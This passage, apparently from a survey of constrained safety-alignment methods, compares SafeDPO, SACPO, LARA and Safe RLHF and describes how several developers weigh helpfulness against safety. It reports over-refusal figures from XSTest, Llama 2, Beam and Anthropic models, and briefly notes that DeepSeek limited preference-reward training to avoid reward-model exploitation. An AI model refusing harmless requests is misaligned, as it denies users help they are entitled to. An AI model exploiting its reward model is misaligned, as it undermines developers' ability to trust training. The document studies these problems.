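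Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested the same public code with newer scoring models in *SafeDPO* and got quite different results. They rated only 40 to 50 percent of MoCAN's responses safe, even at λ = 2. PeCAN reached 91 percent at λ = 3.2 but was barely more helpful than the SFT model. Huang and colleagues had measured MoCAN's safety improvement with the same first-round Beaver models that labelled its training data, so part of that improvement may not appear when other models score the responses.

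Their theory allows for errors in the scoring models. It bounds the resulting loss of reward and safety in proportion to those errors, measured on the reference model's responses. But a strict safety requirement forces the trained policy away from the reference model, which loosens the bound.

### Applying the two objectives in turn

The formula for π_λ also splits into two factors:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\,r/\beta}\big)\, e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$$

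The bracket, once normalised, is the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then train for safety with the resulting model as the new reference and a KL coefficient of β/λ. In the three-response example, the first stage gives the λ = 0 column. Multiplying those probabilities by e^(−c) and normalising gives exactly the λ = 1 column.

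*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) applies this idea in a method called SACPO. Each stage can use its own preference dataset and its own standard algorithm, such as DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, or KTO, which learns from judgements of individual responses. SACPO needs no reward or cost model, but it does require choosing λ. A variant, P-SACPO, adjusts the balance between helpfulness and safety by averaging the weights of trained models. The paper gives upper bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy and how far it can exceed the safety limit.

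The split is exact only if the first stage reaches its ideal policy, and any error there becomes part of the reference model for the next stage. Huang and colleagues also object that SACPO sets λ conservatively, so it may not solve the original constrained problem. SACPO did better than Safe RLHF in the SACPO paper's tests of 7-billion-parameter models, but not consistently in the later comparison below.

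### SafeDPO: change the pairs instead of finding λ

In the three-response example, the policy that exactly meets a limit of zero still gives the harmful answer 52 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues return to the strict rule that Safe RLHF had relaxed, under which no response may have a positive cost. They set the reward of every harmful response to minus infinity, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \end{cases}$$

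In the example, this policy gives safe advice 87 percent of the time and refuses 13 percent. No value of λ produces the same result. Increasing λ suppresses the harmful answer, but it also favours whichever response has the lowest cost, so at λ = 3 the policy refuses 75 percent of the time. The strict rule does not favour a response for being safer than necessary.

SafeDPO trains towards this policy by changing the preference data. It needs only helpfulness preferences and a safe-or-harmful label for each response. For each pair:

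- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are harmful, discard the pair.

For the examples in Safe RLHF's annotation scheme, these rules keep the bribery pair, swap the serial killer pair so that the refusal is preferred, and discard the pair about stealing government secrets.

The loss is DPO's with a margin Δ. Here s is DPO's score, β log(π/π_ref), and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one:

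$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w - s_l - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\big]$$

The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one harmful response. If the safe response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 8.0 with Δ = 10, the value used in the main experiments. Training with the margin therefore continues to lower the harmful response's probability. In theory, the margin doesn't change the best policy, because that policy already gives harmful responses zero probability.

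With Δ = 0, SafeDPO is ordinary DPO on Xu and colleagues' safety-first labels, without the pairs in which both responses are harmful. Xu and colleagues had measured a safety rate of 80.8 percent in this setup. The closely related Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization also merges safety and helpfulness into one ranking and trains on it with a supervised loss, so the rule for merging them replaces λ.

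### How SafeDPO compares with Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 version of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the result as the starting point for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three forms of DPO. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they used the published models. Each model gave one response to each of about 800 test prompts. The Beaver project's unified reward and cost models scored the responses, and GPT-4 graded them separately. The reward scale below sets SFT at 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness at 10, and GPT-4's helpfulness grades run from 1 to 10.

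| Method | Helpful, reward model | Safe, cost model | Helpful, GPT-4 | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00 | 45.5% | 4.25 | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 10.00 | 37.6% | 4.32 | 43.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness preferences | 0.52 | 75.7% | 6.69 | 83.8% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 9.08 | 49.8% | 5.43 | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 7.68 | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 7.59 | 96.1% |
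| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.5% | 7.69 | 94.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 8.14 | 100.0% |

Both judges rated SafeDPO the safest method, and it was slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF. Removing pairs whose preferred answer was harmful did little to improve safety by itself, so the swapped pairs and the margin matter. GPT-4's grades are a poor measure of helpfulness because it gave low grades to harmful answers even when they did exactly what the user asked.

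The advantage also held across random seeds. Over three runs each, SafeDPO's average cost was −6.23 (standard error 0.13), while Safe RLHF's was −2.66 (standard error 0.63). Safe RLHF's results varied more, and the run in the table was one of its better ones.

Human evaluators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost the same. Five people judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions. They called 94.3 percent of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9 percent helpful, compared with 93.2 and 49.7 percent for Safe RLHF. They judged about 6 percent of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, while GPT-4 had found none in the full test, so GPT-4 was probably too lenient.

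GPT-5.1 compared the two models' responses directly. It rated SafeDPO's response less harmful in 58 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 36 percent, with the rest tied. It rated SafeDPO's response more helpful in 66 percent of comparisons, and in 60 percent of those where both responses were safe.

SafeDPO's safety comes with more refusals of harmless requests. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless prompts worded like dangerous ones. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4 percent of these, compared with 3.2 percent for Safe RLHF. On the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts, GPT-5.1 judged 100 percent of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 84.5 percent of Safe RLHF's.

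The difference in training cost is much clearer than the difference in quality:

| | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | 23 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| Reward and cost model training | None | 37 minutes |
| Networks needed to train the policy | 2 | 6 |
| Harmlessness rankings | Not needed | Needed |

Including the scoring models, Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long on the same kind of machine, which had 16 A100 GPUs.

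Kim and colleagues also graded the models with the first-round Beaver scoring models, which closely resemble the ones that guided their Safe RLHF run. On these, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 on helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.3, but with the unified models SafeDPO was ahead. The choice of scoring model can therefore reverse a ranking. This bears on much of the evidence for constrained training, because the first-round models were also used to grade C-DPO and MoCAN.

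The experiments are less clear about which part of SafeDPO accounts for its results. Results stayed good for margins between 0 and 20, though a margin of 50 made responses less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the changed pairs matter most and that a margin adds only modest gains to ordinary DPO. But when DPO was trained on harmlessness preferences, a margin of 10 raised the share of safe responses from 76.8 to 93.9 percent and also improved helpfulness. That is close to SafeDPO's 97.2 percent in the same test, although SafeDPO was still more helpful. On models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, more than 95 percent of SafeDPO's responses were safe.

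Another group, Chittepu and colleagues, got a less favourable result for SafeDPO. They implemented it from the paper's description and trained Llama 3.2 3B on BeaverTails. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both the unified Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. The two groups used different models and data, so it is still unclear which method is better when both are tuned well, though SafeDPO's savings hold either way.

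### What fixed pairs leave out

| Method | Data or scores needed | Policies trained | Fresh responses checked during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Response pairs, reward model, cost model | One per round, for 15 rounds | Yes, to adjust λ |
| MoCAN | Prompts, reward model, cost model | One | No |
| PeCAN | Preferences for helpfulness and for safety | Three | No |
| SACPO | A dataset for each objective | One, in two stages | No |
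| SafeDPO | Helpfulness preferences, safety labels | One | No |

All five methods learn from responses that existed before the current round of training. Their proofs assume the data covers every possible response, but a real dataset covers only a few, so the methods share DPO's weakness with responses that nobody rated. PPO might generate such a response during training, and the cost model could then penalise it if it was harmful.

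SafeDPO's relabelling worsens the coverage problem by dropping from training any prompt that appears only with harmful responses. These may be the prompts on which the starting model most needs correction. Safe RLHF can still use them, because its policy generates new responses and its cost model distinguishes severe from mild harm. SafeDPO's theory assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. This is reasonable, since a refusal is nearly always possible, but the dataset may still contain no safe response for a given prompt.

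Relabelling also depends on accurate labels, and existing safety datasets contain some wrong ones. If a label wrongly marks a good answer as harmful, SafeDPO swaps the pair and trains the model against the good answer, and the margin strengthens that effect. This could contribute to the refusals on XSTest, although the paper does not test that explanation. Errors in the cost model have a similar effect in C-DPO and MoCAN.

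The held-out checks described in the previous section could catch some of these failures. They would take little time compared with the time saved by not running PPO, but fixing the failures they found would require new responses and another round of training.

### LARA: apply the trade-off while generating text

The constraint can also be applied without training the policy. In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues introduced Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which finds λ* on sampled responses and then uses r − λ*c to choose among responses as the model generates them. In the main version, the unchanged model generates 20 responses to each prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest r − λ*c.

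The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B at several limits:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
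| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

LARA met every limit for which it found a solution. But it can only select from responses the model already generates, so the helpfulness lost for each further gain in safety rises steeply near a limit of −4.5, and no value of λ can reach −5. Training could meet stricter limits by making rare safe responses more common.

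The theory behind the calibration is weaker than these results. Best-of-20 differs from π_λ because it always picks the highest-scoring response, whereas π_λ only makes high-scoring responses more likely. Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is far too loose to use. Even if rewards, costs and λ never exceeded 1 and β were 1, the bound would allow an error of about 345 in the average cost with 20 responses per prompt.

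Chittepu and colleagues found that, on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, LARA with best-of-20 was more helpful than their version of SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to the unified Beaver models. Safe RLHF did better than both. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing λ made almost no difference. They point out that this judge's grades for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models), so it may be poor at detecting a trade-off between them. The change may also have been small, since moving from λ = 0 to the calibrated value lowered the average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13.

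LARA suits a developer whose safety limit changes often, because a new limit requires a new λ but no retraining. But every reply requires 20 generations, each scored by a reward model and a cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also tried three versions that adjust the probability of each token as the model writes, but all were less helpful than the SFT model. Two of them scored partial responses poorly, and the best used a network trained to predict the reward or cost still to come.

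## How do the methods treat requests where helping would cause harm?

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. A model can refuse, give step-by-step instructions, or describe the common methods in general terms and explain how owners can protect themselves. Many people would prefer the general overview, but whether a training method favours it depends on the scores each answer gets and how the method combines them. The invented scores below follow Safe RLHF, where a higher reward means a more helpful answer and a positive cost means a harmful one.

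| Answer | Reward r | Cost c | r − 0.2c | r − 0.5c | r − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Full instructions | 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −7 |
| General overview | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The instructions score highest at a weight of 0.2, the overview at 0.5 and the refusal at 2. The overview scores highest only at weights between 1/3 and 2/3. Above that range, the refusal's lower cost outweighs its lower reward, even though the overview is already safe. In the fixed-weight runs by Dai and colleagues, low weights similarly favoured helpfulness and high weights favoured harmlessness.

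### What each method does with the three answers

RRHF adopts its scorer's ranking. If the scorer weights cost at 0.32, the instructions rank first, with 1.40 against the overview's 1.32. At a weight of 0.34, the overview ranks first, with 1.34 against 1.30. RRHF's imitation loss trains the model to copy the top-ranked answer, so this small change in weight switches the target from the instructions to the overview. DPO also follows the preferences it receives, including whatever weights annotators had in mind when they gave a single overall preference.

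In Safe RLHF, developers choose a limit on average cost, and training finds the weight. Suppose this is the only prompt, the reference model gives the three answers equally often, and β is 1. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Full instructions | General overview | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 28% | 48% | 23% |
| −1 | 0.52 | 16% | 51% | 33% |
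| −3 | 0.93 | 1% | 31% | 68% |

Tightening the limit from −1 to −3 nearly eliminates the instructions but doubles the refusals. A policy that always gave the overview would have an average cost of −1 and fail the stricter limit, although every answer would be safe. In real training the average covers many prompts, so very low costs on other prompts can let a policy meet the limit while still giving overviews here, or harmful answers. RePO, Peng and colleagues' fix, penalizes only positive costs, so it ranks the overview first at any weight above 0.4 and never ranks the refusal first.

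The safety-first labels that Xu and colleagues used with PPO also rank the overview first, followed by the refusal and then the instructions, because helpfulness is used only to rank safe answers against each other. There is no weight to tune, but the ranking depends heavily on which answers annotators label harmful. If they label the overview harmful, the refusal is the only safe answer and ranks first.

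| Method | Where people settle the trade-off | Top answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF and DPO | Preference labels or the reward model | Whichever the scorer prefers |
| Fixed weighting | Weight on cost | Depends on the weight |
| Safe RLHF | Limit on average cost, and the labels that set the cost scale | Depends on the limit |
| RePO | Boundary between safe and harmful, and the cap on λ | Overview, if λ exceeds 0.4 |
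| Safety-first labels | Boundary between safe and harmful | Overview |

The scorer matters in every row of the table. Safe RLHF's annotation guide ranks a refusal that adds advice as less harmful than a flat one, so a cost model that learned this well might give some partial answers a lower cost than a flat refusal. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a written description of what counts as safe along with each response, so a developer can change the standard by editing text instead of collecting new labels.

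### How often do trained models refuse harmless requests?

To measure over-refusal, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, created the benchmark that Kim and colleagues later used to test SafeDPO. Its safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Its unsafe prompts serve as a check, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Three of the researchers sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. These are the results on the safe prompts:

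| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Removing the system prompt from Llama 2 halved its refusals, so training was only part of the cause. Mistral had a low refusal rate without a system prompt, but it also complied with the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 best balanced helpfulness and safety, answering most of the safe prompts and refusing all but one of the unsafe ones.

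Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused legitimate requests more often. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

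An average helpfulness score can therefore hide over-refusal almost completely. The test set of ordinary prompts measures how often users in general will meet a false refusal, while the set of borderline prompts measures how well the model separates harmful requests from similar harmless ones. A nurse or a crime novelist may send many more borderline requests than the average user.

In the XSTest comparison by Kim and colleagues, Safe RLHF refused far fewer safe prompts than SafeDPO, but its responses to unsafe prompts were also less safe. Its lower refusal rate therefore does not prove that it is better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) similarly found, in a comparison of four models on a newer test called XSB, that models with low refusal rates on safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9 percent of the test's 340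 safe prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4 percent.

XSTest may also be getting too easy for current models, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). *OR-Bench* (2024) is a larger alternative. It includes a hard set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse, plus 600 toxic prompts that, like XSTest's unsafe prompts, they should refuse.

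Over-refusal developed during reinforcement learning in Beam, a much larger model with 501 billion parameters. Its weights can be downloaded from the company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on the version used for safety and alignment raised its rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3 percent relative to the SFT model, but cut its rate of answering harmless requests by 10.5 percent. Reflection then merged this version with one trained for coding and reasoning by training a single model to learn from both. This lowered the first rate by 4.4 percent and raised the second by 9.9 percent. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the merged model refused or redirected harmful requests about 3.5 percent more often than the SFT model and answered harmless ones about 1.6 percent less often.

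Beam's training data may have contributed to the shift, since the safety tasks contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, but the report does not isolate the effect of that ratio. In a test on an earlier version, increasing the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, cut over-refusals by 48.7 percent and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1 percent. Most experiments with Safe RLHF and its successors used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so their over-refusal rates may not carry over to larger models.

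### Does training for preferences damage other abilities?

Preference training can damage abilities that its scores do not measure. For example, training the base Mistral model with RRHF made it lose most of its accuracy in school mathematics.

Meta saw a smaller regression with a method similar to RRHF. For most of Llama 2's development, the team sampled several responses per prompt, chose the one with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. Up to the third version, they used only responses from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem. A similar change could help RRHF when developers repeat the sampling and training, since each round otherwise narrows the range of responses the model imitates.

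In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with these rewards could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

### A low harm rate does not mean good answers

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety measure that counts polite refusals as safe cannot detect over-refusal. The paper therefore adds an over-refusal rate, which checks only whether a response opens like a standard refusal. This rate would wrongly count a useful overview as a refusal if it began with an apology.

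At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a different team from the one behind RRHF, graded the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. This is how the measures would treat the three answers about car theft:

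| Measure | Refusal | General overview | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| Refusal check based on opening words | Refusal | Refusal if it opens with an apology | Not a refusal |
| OpenAI's helpfulness scale | 1 | 3 | Not graded, because harmful |

Only the last measure distinguishes the refusal from the overview. But averaging helpfulness over safe responses alone can mislead because it leaves out the model's harmful answers, so readers also need the safety rate.

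How a response should be graded also depends on whether the request is harmful. XSTest counts a response as a full refusal if it only offers an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. That makes sense for a harmless request, but an alternative may be the best available answer to a harmful one. Averaging over both kinds of request can also hide differences in how methods perform on each. For example, PRO led RRHF by 9.0 points on HH's harmless subset and by 0.3 on a helpful subset.

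### How leading developers combine helpfulness and safety

#### Llama 2: one score or the other

Meta's two reward models resemble Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, but Meta combined them with a fixed rule instead of a limit on average cost. With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

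Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. Suppose that, for the car theft request, the refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, the overview scores 0.70 and 0.60, and the instructions score 0.05 and 0.90. If the prompt has a safety tag, only safety counts, so the refusal scores highest at 0.95. Without the tag, the overview scores highest at 0.60, because the instructions fall below the safety threshold and receive their safety score of 0.05. The tag therefore determines whether the model learns to refuse or to help within limits.

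The threshold was an incomplete safeguard for untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, it flagged only 55 percent of the unsafe responses, though 89 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

Meta's figures partly support using two reward models. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model was right 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent.

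#### DeepSeek-R1: separate rewards on separate prompts

DeepSeek also trained two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each judged four times by an earlier DeepSeek model. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored both the written reasoning and the final answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

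Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and responses to it were scored only with that dataset's reward, so training never weighed the two scores against each other on one prompt. If the question about car theft were in the safety dataset, the overview would earn no extra reward for being more useful than a refusal. The model could still learn to be helpful from other prompts, but the safety reward would not teach it to give the most useful safe answer.

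#### GPT-5: helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with a method it calls safe-completions, which scores both qualities on the same response and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with OpenAI's written safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Clearly explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative also raises h. If the refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1, the overview h = 0.6 and s = 1, and the instructions h = 1 and s = 0, their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.

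Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) still allows a trade-off in borderline cases. A more detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would score 0.7, higher than the fully compliant overview. The value judgement is therefore made partly in the policy and partly in how sharply the safety score falls for a minor violation.

OpenAI adopted this approach because its earlier training made refusals depend too much on how users phrased their requests. Its o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information. Under the new policy, the model should consider whether its response would make harm materially easier. It can give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, for example, but not specific instructions. It should decline even a normally allowed request if the user states a clear plan to cause harm.

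Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, as well as the released o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
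| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differed in many other ways. It shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. In automated grading of about 9,000 prompts, the same method raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than one point on the four-point scale. Part of that gain is expected, since both the training reward and the scale give credit for safe alternatives, but human reviewers who did not use such a scale also found a gain in helpfulness.

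The remaining unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. However, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment was slightly less safe than the baseline on malicious requests about illicit activity. OpenAI compared its method with refusal training, not Safe RLHF, so the experiment does not show whether multiplying the two scores works better than Safe RLHF's limit on cost.

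#### Beam: refusals and redirections count equally

Beam's safety training uses a simpler rule. A response passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses or redirects a harmful one. Any other response fails. If the judge treats the car-theft request as harmful and the overview as a redirection, the overview and the refusal both pass, so the safety reward does not favour the more useful one. A separate helpfulness reward, which penalises unwarranted refusals, may supply some of the missing incentive to be useful.

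In Reflection's own conversational test, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but it also fails to answer 18.5 percent of harmless ones.

Reflection's work also helps explain why a good reward may not be enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* models how a behaviour spreads during GRPO training:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, g is its reward advantage over the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training setup. With the same advantage, partial answers that make up 1 percent of responses become more common about 25 times more slowly than those that make up half. Across 318 training runs, a related equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward. A developer who wants partial answers may therefore need to train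 the model to give them before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI did this in GPT-5's supervised fine-tuning, with examples of direct answers, partial answers and refusals that offer alternatives.

#### Claude: aims and refusal rates, but no reward formula

Anthropic's documents describe similar goals. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card (Anthropic, 2025) discusses reducing refusals through "non-harmful compliance". Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to act in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Neither statement gives a formula for combining helpfulness and safety, so neither is evidence for or against the use of Safe RLHF, RRHF or a similar method.

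Anthropic's results still show the trade-off in recent models. In June 2026, it reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But on coding requests related to cybersecurity, it found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Some refusals in deployed products come from separate classifiers rather than the model's training. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Fable 5.1 and accepts that they will block some harmless requests related to cybersecurity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should allow and retrained it, so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests. Changing the language model's reward would not have removed those blocks, so a test of over-refusal needs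 to establish whether the model or a classifier stopped the answer.
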